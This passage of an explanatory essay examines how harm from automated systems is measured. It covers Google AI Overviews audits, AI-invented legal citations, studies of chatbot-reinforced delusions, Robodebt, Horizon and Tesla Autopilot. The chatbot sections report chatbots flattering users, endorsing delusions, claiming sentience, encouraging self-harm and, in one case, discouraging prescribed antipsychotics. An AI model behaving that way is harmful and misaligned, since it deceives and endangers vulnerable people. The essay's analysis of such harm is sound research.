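Google's AI Overviews put a generated answer above the ordinary search results, so people may see one without choosing to use a chatbot. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Oumi, an AI start-up, audited them for the *New York Times*. Oumi examined 4,326 Google searches using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI's researchers used to show how guessing raises test scores. Because each question has a known answer, the marking depends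 less on opinion than the journalists' marking did.

Oumi ran the test in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85 to 91 per cent. Oumi also checked whether the pages linked in each summary supported it. The share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37 to 56 per cent. So the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54 to about 40 per cent.

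Summaries are thus more likely than before to be right, but readers who follow the links to check them are less likely to find what they need. Both changes give readers a reason to stop checking. Oumi claimed in the headline of its own report that half of AI Overviews are untrustworthy, but that half includes right answers with poor links as well as wrong answers. The Decoder also notes that Google told reporters the study had "serious holes".

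The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) reports Oumi's estimate that Google serves tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and a 9 per cent error rate would mean about 51 million wrong answers. This assumes every search produces a summary. If one search in seven did, the figure would be about 7 million.

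It also treats the public's searches as if they were SimpleQA questions, although real searches range from looking for a website's address to asking whether a rash is dangerous. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues used a sample closer to real use, 1,508 queries that people had made about pregnancy and baby care. Many such questions have no single correct answer, so marking the responses takes more judgement.

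### Invented cases in court

In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the opposing side and the judge questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. The case, Mata v. Avianca, is an early entry in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database started in 2025 by Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris.

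Charlotin's database had 1,455 cases in May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated tools. He includes decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody relied on material that AI invented, plus a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. He does not try to list every fake citation. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counts suspected cases as well as confirmed ones, so its total is not directly comparable with Charlotin's British entries.

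*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) points out that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. In October 2026, Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 entries from the United States, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Self-represented people may make more errors because they cannot recognise a suspicious citation. They may also get caught more often, because a lawyer on the other side looks for weaknesses in their filings.

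A list of discovered cases cannot give an error rate, because its length depends on three unknown quantities:

cases found = filings that used AI × share with invented material × share of those that a court notices and Charlotin finds

If the last share is a quarter, 500 cases could come from 20,000 filings, of which one in ten contain invented material, or from 2 million, of which one in a thousand do. The first rate would be a disaster for the courts, while the second might compare well with the rate of careless human errors.

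Changes in the count are just as hard to interpret. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and he may be right. But the count would also fall if judges stopped remarking on an error they now see every week, or if AI tools began to misdescribe real cases instead of inventing them, which is harder to spot. The counts for recent quarters may still rise as he finds more decisions from those months. Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases. That judgement, like the alarming one, requires an estimate of how many filings used AI.

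To measure how often an AI tool hallucinates, researchers have to choose the questions and check every answer. In a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Magesh and colleagues did this for leading AI legal research tools, which look up documents before they answer. The tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 per cent of queries. This rate applies to the tools' answers, so a lawyer who reads each case before citing it could use the same tool for years without citing an invented case in a filing.

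### Who believed it, and what they would have done otherwise

A wrong answer does harm only if someone believes it or acts on it and ends up worse off than they would have been without it. Few audits observe whether any of these things happen. The journalists who marked the news answers were looking for faults, while an ordinary reader might skim an answer and forget it, or notice that it was out of date. The EBU and BBC cite separate research in which many people trusted AI assistants to be accurate. But someone who trusts assistants in general may not believe a particular error, and the trials with doctors found people rejecting right advice as well as following wrong advice.

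Court filings are an exception, because someone acted on the output. In 2026, a senior British prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent in the High Court. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a *Guardian* report that the reference is understood to have come from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. Oumi's audit could have marked such an answer wrong, but it could not have shown that anyone used it in court.

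It is even harder to establish what people would have done without AI. Suppose search summaries give 9 wrong answers to 100 questions. They leave people better informed if the same people would have got 15 wrong answers from the ordinary results, but worse informed if they would have got only 4. The Decoder makes this point about Oumi's test, which did not include a group who searched without the summaries. The comparison could also favour AI for some people in court. As Hicks notes, many people who represent themselves do so because they cannot get a lawyer, and without AI's flawed argument they may have a worse one or none.

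Even Obermeyer and colleagues, who could see which patients the hospital enrolled, did not compare the program with doctors choosing patients without it. Doctors might have passed over the same patients or different ones. The researchers also did not measure how much worse off patients were for missing a place. That would take a trial that compared patients' health at hospitals using the old target with patients' health at hospitals using the new one.

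## Delusions in chat logs and medical records

Psychiatrists, and researchers who collect chat logs, start with people who came to believe something false during long conversations with a chatbot, which is where most audits stop. They then have to work out what the chatbot contributed.

People who debate the link between chatbots and delusions often confuse three claims: that chatbots appear in delusions, that they make delusions worse, and that they cause delusions in people who were well. Researchers can establish the first from a patient's account. To show that a chatbot made a delusion worse, they need some idea of how the illness would have gone without it, and to show that it caused the delusion, they also need to know that the person was well beforehand. The popular term "AI psychosis" covers all three, but it is not a diagnosis. In medical records, "delusion" has the narrower psychiatric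 sense of a belief that stays fixed despite contrary evidence.

### A manic episode with a transcript

A man in his thirties with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department after a week of racing thoughts. He had slept about five hours in six nights and believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected. His symptoms began after he took a large dose of psilocybin mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, at a recreational event. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes his treatment and quotes from his conversation with ChatGPT (GPT-4o).

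He had been using the chatbot to make sense of the drug experience. When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, it replied that he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness". When he asked what mania was, it said that people with mania usually lose insight, and took his question as a sign that he still had it. By that reasoning, no patient who wonders whether he is ill could be ill. He also asked whether its answers were correct, and it said they were correct for his situation.

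The chatbot gave him some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. But it discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed, and he refused the drug, citing the chatbot's advice. The doctors detained him under mental health law. In hospital he agreed to take olanzapine, and his care plan included the words "no ChatGPT". Over two weeks his sleep returned to normal and his grandiose ideas weakened.

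His recovery doesn't show how much the ban on ChatGPT helped, because he was also sleeping, taking medication and away from recreational drugs. Shah and Morrin consider the recreational drugs the more likely cause of the episode and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. He gave the chatbot as a reason for refusing olanzapine, which looks like the most direct harm. But he refused olanzapine again during a later hospital stay, after his care plan had restricted his use of chatbots, so he might have refused it the first time without the chatbot's encouragement.

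The man's own account fits the pattern in which earlier usefulness leads to misplaced trust. He had relied on AI at home and at work for several years and had come to trust it as a source. During the episode he ignored his family, friends and doctors, and the conversation never had to end because the computer could always produce another reply. Later he gave the same prompt to a different language model and got a suggestion to speak to a doctor.

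Even when a previously healthy person develops delusions while using a chatbot, there tend to be other possible causes. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) summarises the case of a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat log, the chatbot encouraged the belief and reassured her that she was not crazy. She had also been short of sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant.

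Olisaeloka and colleagues also describe an Ontario man who began by using ChatGPT for his son's assignment and over three weeks became convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. He had no previous psychiatric diagnosis, but this is limited evidence that he had been well, because many people with symptoms never see a psychiatrist. He has since sued OpenAI. In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against the company, alleging dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. A complaint gives only one side's account, but a trial could reveal full chat logs and medical histories.

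### Nineteen users who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, by Jared Moore and colleagues, examines the complete chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families did. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o where the model was known. Participants came through a survey, journalists or the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who feel that AI has harmed them.

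About half the logs included pseudoscientific theories, and about half included discussions of whether the AI was sentient. Because of the chatbot's mistaken explanation of some physics, one participant believed they had found a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. Another showed the chatbot articles and friends' accounts that contradicted its claims to be conscious, but it dismissed them. A third started writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

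The researchers drew up 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient. There were too many messages to code by hand, so they used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score from 0 to 10 how well each relevant code fitted each message, given the three messages before it. They counted a code as present if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for codes about serious harm and a few others.

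The researchers then checked 560 of the model's labels by having three people judge each message without seeing the label. The model agreed with the majority 77.9 per cent of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.57 against the majority, and the human raters scored 0.61 against one another. Most of the model's errors were false positives. It flagged 116 messages that people had not marked and missed 8 that they had. Among the 280 messages chosen at random, it flagged 49 and people marked 25. The published frequencies are therefore probably too high, some by a lot.

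The table gives the average frequency across participants, so the results aren't dominated by the one person whose logs supplied 31 per cent of all the messages. The last column shows how many of the flagged messages in the check were confirmed by a majority of the human reviewers.

| What the model looked for | Share of messages flagged | Flags confirmed in the check |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% of chatbot messages | 15 of 18 |
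| Chatbot attributes grand significance to the user or the ideas | 37.5% of chatbot messages | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 36.7% of chatbot messages | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% of chatbot messages | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot presents itself as sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages | 13 of 14 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% of user messages | 8 of 12 |

The figure for claims of sentience looks solid, but the one for grand significance looks unreliable. If only 4 in 13 flags are right, the true share would be nearer 12 per cent. However, 13 messages are too few for a precise correction, and the human raters often disagreed with each other about this code.

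The researchers read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent. The 9.9 per cent figure may be too high, because raters confirmed only 3 of the 10 flags they checked for this behaviour. For violent thoughts, the paper gives two rates of encouragement, 17 and 33.3 per cent. These rates describe very few people, as only three participants sent five or more messages with suicidal thoughts and only two sent as many with violent ones. One participant died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot.

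Moore and colleagues also found that conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages at the same stage. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, they continued more than 50 per cent longer. Such messages may keep people talking. But people already absorbed in a conversation may also be more likely to steer it towards romance, in which case their attachment would explain both the message and the length.

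These figures don't measure how common delusional conversations are. The researchers recruited people who reported harm and excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, so every participant's logs were certain to show some. The logs would look the same whether these 19 people came from a thousand users or from hundreds of millions.

The sample also lacks a comparison group. A chatbot that affirmed these users in 65 per cent of its messages may have affirmed everyone else just as often. If so, flattery could still harm a susceptible few, but researchers could not use its frequency to distinguish a dangerous conversation from a harmless one. To find out, they would have to apply the same codes to the logs of similar people who used the same model heavily and came to no harm.

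### What keeps a delusional conversation going

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the logs of the same 19 people to examine whether users' delusional messages were followed by delusional messages from the chatbot, or the other way round. In its statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades over time. A message can affect the other party's later messages or the sender's own, which makes four pathways.

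The table gives strengths in log-odds, so an increase of 1.09 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 3, and an increase of 0.38 multiplies them by about 1.5. The last column shows the accumulated effect of all earlier messages, averaged over the whole data set.

| Pathway | Initial strength | Turns for the push to halve | Average accumulated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's messages on its own later ones | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.09 |
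| User's messages on their own later ones | 1.01 | 2.4 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot's messages on the user's | 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| User's messages on the chatbot's | 5.68 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

A user's delusional message has a very strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but less than a thousandth of that effect remains after five turns. When the chatbot itself writes a delusional message, about a quarter of the effect on its own later replies remains after five turns. If it repeats the delusion before the earlier effect has faded, the effects add up. On this evidence, the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages did more to sustain the delusions than its agreement with the user's latest message.

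This is plausible because a language model generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own previous replies. Once it has called a theory revolutionary, that verdict is part of the text it continues. The Bayesian simulation of a flattered user left out this effect, since its chatbot responded only to the opinion the user had just voiced. Starting a new conversation should remove some of the accumulated text, though people can carry it over. One of the 19 participants saved a message that preserved the chatbot's adopted personality and repeatedly pasted it into new conversations.

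Mehta and colleagues also tested whether the chatbot influenced the user. When they removed that influence from their model, it predicted the messages much less well. So a chatbot's delusional messages help predict what the user will write next, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. We would expect this if the chatbot reinforced the delusion, but it doesn't prove that it did. If a user spends forty messages on a theory of time travel and then asks for help with a tax form, delusional messages from both sides will cluster in the first part because of the topic, even if neither side changes the other's mind.

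The labels could also exaggerate the clustering. Gemini labelled each message with the three preceding messages included in its input, so an obviously delusional message may have made it more likely to flag the ones that followed. A message that endorses a delusion also does not show how firmly the user believes it. The researchers acknowledge that their method establishes the order of events but not causation. They say it would be unethical to test for causation by having a chatbot try to draw people into long delusional episodes.

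### What psychiatric records count

Medical records include patients who never donated a chat log or spoke to a journalist, and the total number of patients is known. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for AI-related words in the records of people who had received mental health care. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read the remaining notes. Of 215,712 patients, 73 met the criteria.

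The researchers sorted these patients into three groups. For 28, the notes described chatbot use that had worsened the psychosis. For another 28, the notes described a delusion involving AI but recorded no chatbot use. The other 17 had used a chatbot for ordinary purposes, such as finding recipes.

| | Chatbot use worsened psychosis | AI in delusion, no recorded chatbot use | Ordinary chatbot use |
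|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 28 | 28 | 17 |
| Median age | 27.5 | 36.5 | 29 |
| In a first psychotic episode | 17 | 8 | 3 |
| Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | 16 | 22 | 14 |
| Earlier psychiatric medication | 25 | 24 | 16 |

The 28 patients whose psychosis worsened are 0.013 per cent of the 215,712 who received mental health care, or about 1 in 7,700. The researchers describe this rate as conditional on a diagnosis of psychosis, which could mislead, because the 215,712 include people treated for any mental health problem. Only patients diagnosed with psychosis could count as cases, so the rate among them must be higher, but the researchers do not report it.

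Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, a significantly larger share than in either of the other groups. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable to chatbots early in a psychotic illness. The difference could also arise because doctors take a fuller history when someone first becomes psychotic, which gives them more chances to ask about chatbots. A first episode of psychosis also does not mean that the patient was previously well. Of the 28 patients, 25 had taken psychiatric medication before, so at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients had.

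The researchers also classified the chatbot's role in each case. It had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases, become the object of the delusion in six, and brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. One case fitted no category. The records therefore give far more support to the claim that chatbots worsen psychosis than to the claim that they cause it. Even in the three cases where the chatbot appeared to cause the symptoms, the evidence comes from doctors' notes made after the patient fell ill.

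The researchers also had a category for chatbots that develop a harmful story with the user over many exchanges, but they placed nobody in it, even though the donated logs are full of such exchanges. The most likely reason for this difference is that doctors' notes seldom include the conversation. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, points out that some patients mention their chatbot but not what they told it.

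Aarhus University's *New research* summarises an earlier study of psychiatric records in central Denmark by Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard. They searched the records of 53,974 patients from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings. Notes on 126 patients contained one of these words. Two of the researchers read the notes and judged that 38 patients' chatbot use was compatible with harm to their mental health. Delusions were the largest category, with 11 patients, followed by suicidality or self-harm with six and eating disorders with five. Thirty-two patients used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to understand their symptoms or ease loneliness.

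"Compatible with harm" is a looser standard than a finding of harm, and the Danish count covers many conditions besides psychosis. These differences alone could explain why the Danish rate, 0.07 per cent, is five times Vanderbilt's. Counting only the 11 patients with delusions, the Danish rate is 0.02 per cent.

Both studies probably missed many cases, because no rule required staff to ask about chatbots. Danish staff mentioned one in the notes of only 0.23 per cent of patients. If only a tenth of all the patients used chatbots, staff recorded fewer than one user in forty. At Vanderbilt, a single psychologist reported seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after sustained conversations with AI, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*. Some of them may be among the 28, but seven from one clinician in a year is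 a lot compared with 28 from the whole centre in more than three years. Neither study includes people who never sought treatment.

Multiplying the Danish cases by forty would be wrong, however, because the notes probably capture a larger share of harmful chatbot use than of harmless use. A doctor is more likely to write down that a patient uses a chatbot if it seems to be making the patient worse. Østergaard, who leads the Danish group, told Aarhus University that the known cases are only a small part of the total. He also attributed part of the rise in recorded cases to growing awareness among staff. That awareness might also lead some doctors to blame a chatbot for a relapse that had another cause.

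### OpenAI's estimate

AI companies can see conversations that never reach a doctor. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.01 per cent of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Shah and Morrin convert the share of users to 560,000 people a week, which implies about 800 million weekly users. They note that the estimate relied on automated analysis and had not been peer reviewed.

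Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013 per cent converges with OpenAI's figures, but the numbers measure different things. The Vanderbilt study counted, over more than three years, psychiatric patients whose psychosis a chatbot had apparently worsened. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of psychosis or mania in one week, whatever the cause. The Danish rate also happens to be 0.07 per cent, but it includes eating disorders and obsessive checking.

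A weekly share does not measure how many people are affected in a year. The yearly total would be 560,000 if the same users showed signs every week, and about 29 million if they were different people each week. The detector's accuracy also matters a great deal for rare conditions. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 user in 2,000 would produce 400,000 false alarms among 800 million users. It can also miss people who describe a crisis in words it does not recognise.

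OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by letting outsiders check a sample of the conversations. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised records of harm, and of borderline cases, with independent researchers and public health authorities. Such checks are useful because they can identify unreliable labels, as Moore and colleagues found when they checked Gemini's. But even an accurate count would include people who were ill before they started using ChatGPT.

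### Other explanations and how to test them

Illness can lead to heavy chatbot use as well as result from it. A person in a manic state may talk rapidly, sleep very little and have many ideas at four in the morning, when only a chatbot is available. The long conversation would then be a symptom. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that people with an existing vulnerability turn to intensive use, which worsens their illness but does not start it.

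Another possibility is that a chatbot may supply only the theme of a delusion. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026) point out in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* that people with psychosis have built the technology of their time into their beliefs for over a century. A classic paper of 1919 described patients who believed that a machine was influencing them, in one version through invisible wires attached to the bed. Similarly, the Vanderbilt records include 28 patients whose delusions involved AI but whose notes recorded no chatbot use. Without chatbots, such a patient might have had an equally severe delusion about satellites. But unlike satellites, chatbots answer questions and can advise a patient to refuse medication.

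Coincidence could also explain such cases. If 1 adult in 5,000 has a first psychotic episode each year and chatbots have no effect on this, 160,000 of 800 million users would still have one each year. Many would have talked to a chatbot in the week before, and some of their logs would be alarming. A few hundred striking cases are therefore no evidence that chatbots have raised the rate.

Bergson and colleagues call for prospective studies that include chat logs. Researchers would enrol people before they fall ill and regularly record their symptoms, sleep, drug use and conversations. This would show whether heavy chatbot use or illness came first, but it would not fully rule out a common cause, such as a bereavement that leads to both.

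A company could separate the explanations by giving a less flattering model to a random group of its users, if users agreed to let researchers see their medical records. Because the assignment was random, this group and the remaining users would on average have the same drug use, sleep and family history. If flattery causes psychosis, the group with the less flattering model would have fewer first episodes. If flattery only worsens psychosis, that group would have about as many episodes, but milder or shorter ones. If illness only drives people to chatbots, or the timing is coincidental, the groups would not differ. If chatbots only supply the theme of a delusion, the groups might differ in how many delusions involved AI, but not in how many people became ill or how severely.

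The trial would have to be very large because first episodes are rare. If flattery raised the yearly rate from 1 in 5,000 to 1.2 in 5,000, researchers would need about 2.2 million people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase within a year. A trial of whether chatbots worsen an existing illness could be far smaller. About 300 patients in each group would be enough if 30 per cent of recently psychotic patients relapsed within a year while using an ordinary chatbot, and 20 per cent did so while using one that questions delusions and refers people to their doctors. A psychiatric service could recruit patients who already use chatbots, so nobody would have to start using one for the trial.

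## Accident investigations and public inquiries

A public inquiry can demand evidence that doctors' notes seldom contain. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied largely on dividing people's annual income by 26 to estimate their fortnightly income. The royal commission on the scheme obtained more than 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

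### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services began the Robodebt scheme in 2015 to recover money it believed it had overpaid to welfare recipients since the 2010–11 financial year. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, but tax office records gave annual income. The department divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight, a method called income averaging. It then calculated debts from the difference between this average and the income people had reported while on benefits, as ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* explains.

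For example, a woman might earn A$26,000 between July and December, or A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. Her job then ends, and she claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights of the financial year, truthfully reporting each fortnight that she has earned nothing. The program divides A$26,000 by 26 and treats her as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

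Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified version of such rules). Someone who earned A$1,000 would be entitled to only A$50. The program therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total, but the woman owes none of it.

The average is also too low for July to December, but this doesn't help her because she claimed nothing in those months. People tend to claim benefits when they are earning little, which is when a yearly average overstates their earnings. The errors therefore tended to create debts rather than cancel out.

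Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the method for the commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging assumes people have stable earnings all year, which is unlikely for those without standard full-time hours. Averaging suits students especially badly because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. In Falk's terms, the program applied the concept of an average competently but could not detect when an average did not fit.

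The department asked people to confirm or correct the figures, and used the average if they did not supply better evidence. To clear herself, the woman in the example would have to find payslips or bank statements showing when she earned the money. Because the scheme reached back to 2010, some people needed records more than five years old.

The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that several oversight bodies held inquiries and a tribunal rejected averaging in many individual cases. But rulings on individual debts did not change the program. The government did not stop raising debts based solely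 on averages until November 2019. By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

Prime Minister Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's finding that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". The government had introduced the scheme as a budget measure, which may help explain why it lasted. A false debt adds as much to the total debts raised as a real one. If someone pays a false debt because she has thrown away the payslips that would disprove it, the payment is still recorded as a successful recovery.

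### Horizon

In 1999 the British Post Office began to install Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Postmasters ran many of these branches under contract, and the Post Office held them liable when Horizon showed a shortfall. Bugs sometimes made Horizon show losses that had never occurred. In the first volume of its report, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees had discovered this before the installation began.

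Postmasters complained about Horizon almost as soon as they had it. The Post Office nevertheless used Horizon data to prosecute postmasters and branch staff in England and Wales from 2000 to 2013, and other authorities did the same in Scotland and Northern Ireland. The inquiry estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence. Thousands more lost their contracts or paid for losses that did not exist. By the end of September 2026, redress schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

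Some innocent people pleaded guilty. Prosecutors often charged a postmaster with both theft and false accounting. A lawyer would explain that a conviction for theft probably meant prison, while a guilty plea to false accounting probably meant a suspended or community sentence. Pleading guilty could therefore be a sensible choice even for someone who had taken nothing. Anyone who saw only the verdict would take it as confirmation that Horizon had been right. Suspended postmasters who got their branches back had usually accepted liability for the shortfall, which also made a false loss look real.

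Families have attributed 13 suicides to false shortfalls. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, makes no definitive finding about the cause of these deaths but considers the connection a real possibility. The inquiry had good reasons for not letting the Post Office challenge victims' evidence about the effect on their lives. Their accounts are strong evidence of widespread suffering, but the first volume contains no findings about exactly what happened in each case.

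Williams found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that Horizon could produce false losses. The Post Office still "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", he writes. Automation bias, the tendency that led pilots in a simulator to shut down an engine on a false alert, therefore does not fully explain the affair. Investigators who sincerely trust the system need to see its errors, but showing those errors to managers who already know about them won't change what they do.

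Williams has left the evidence about who knew what to a later volume. Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* reports that the inquiry had still not published that volume at the end of November 2026, when police were focusing on 15 suspects. The delay is partly because the inquiry must send warning letters to the people and organisations it intends to criticise, so that they can respond before publication. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026) reports that this process was due to last until at least the end of August.

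### The presumption that computers work

English law made Horizon's figures hard to challenge. From 1984, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act made computer records inadmissible unless someone showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing this rule. Since 2000, courts have instead presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums this up as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

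If a defendant can show that the software may not have been working properly, the prosecution has to prove that it was. But she needs evidence of a possible fault to show this. In the Horizon cases, Fujitsu and the Post Office held the best evidence, including records of known bugs, and the Post Office insisted that the system was reliable. A postmaster with only her own receipts could show that she didn't understand the shortfall, but a guilty postmaster might claim the same.

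The presumption that a computer was working correctly can mislead even if most computers work properly most of the time, because prosecutors do not choose accounts at random. Suppose 10,000 branches each balance their accounts once a month, making 120,000 accounts a year. If the software produces a false shortfall in one account in 2,000, it is right 99.95 per cent of the time but still produces 60 false shortfalls a year. If staff also steal money in 60 cases a year, half of the shortfalls an investigator sees are false.

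Restoring the old rule would cause other problems. Computer evidence now appears in many prosecutions, from driving offences to rape, and the government notes that section 69 could apply today to every text message and e-mail. In January 2025 it asked for views on a narrower reform, which would cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but not evidence that a device merely records. The line between generating and recording will be hard to draw. The government proposed to leave out breathalyser readings, for example, although a breathalyser also uses software to turn a measurement into a number.

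The old rule may not have protected everyone either. Before Horizon, some branches used a Post Office program called Capture, and forensic investigators found in 2024 a "reasonable likelihood" that it had caused false shortfalls. In 1998, while section 69 was still in force, a court convicted Patricia Owen, who ran a branch that used Capture, of stealing £6,000. Her family was still waiting for the result of an appeal in February 2026 (Flinders, *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals*). Parliament quashed about 900 Horizon convictions with a single law in 2024, but people convicted on Capture evidence must apply one at a time, and few are likely to have kept their papers for more than 25 years.

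### Drivers as supervisors

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car within its lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, while the driver is supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. Bainbridge thought people did this kind of job badly because it involves monitoring a machine that rarely requires intervention. For years Autopilot checked whether drivers were attentive mainly by sensing small forces on the steering wheel. A hand on the wheel is a proxy for attention, but a driver can keep one there while looking at a phone.

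In 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a barrier in Mountain View, California, killing the driver. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2020 that he had probably been distracted by a game on his phone and had relied too heavily on Autopilot. It also blamed the system's ineffective monitoring of the driver. The board cannot order recalls, but in 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, it had asked six carmakers to find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged. Tesla was the only one that did not reply.

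The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can press carmakers to recall vehicles, carried out a larger investigation, which it closed in April 2024. It reviewed 956 crashes that happened up to August 2023 and set aside 489, for reasons such as insufficient data or another vehicle being at fault. It sorted the other 467 as follows.

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard | 211 |
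| The car left the road when grip was poor, for example in the wet | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver switched off the automatic steering by accident | 111 |

In 59 crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds beforehand, and in 19 of those for at least ten. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a role. It concluded that Autopilot's weak checks on driver attention did not suit a system that drivers could use so freely, and that this mismatch led people to expect more of Autopilot than it could do.

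These counts do not show whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous. To judge that, investigators would need to know how far people drove with and without it on similar roads. The counts are also incomplete, because Tesla learned of crashes mainly through data sent by the cars, and many crashes did not trigger a report.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all of its cars in the United States, for a software update that added warnings and controls. The day NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another into whether the update was adequate, partly because similar crashes had continued and drivers could reverse part of the change. In October 2024 the agency began investigating Tesla's more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving, after four crashes in glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another investigation of that system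 after reports that cars had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road.

Courts and state regulators have since considered whether the driver alone is to blame. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for the death of a woman killed by a driver who had reached for his dropped phone while using Autopilot. It held the driver responsible for the other two-thirds and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. In California, a judge found in late 2025 that the name "Autopilot" misled buyers about what the car could do. In February 2026 the state's motor vehicle department announced that Tesla had stopped using the term in its marketing there and would therefore avoid a 30-day suspension of its sales licence.

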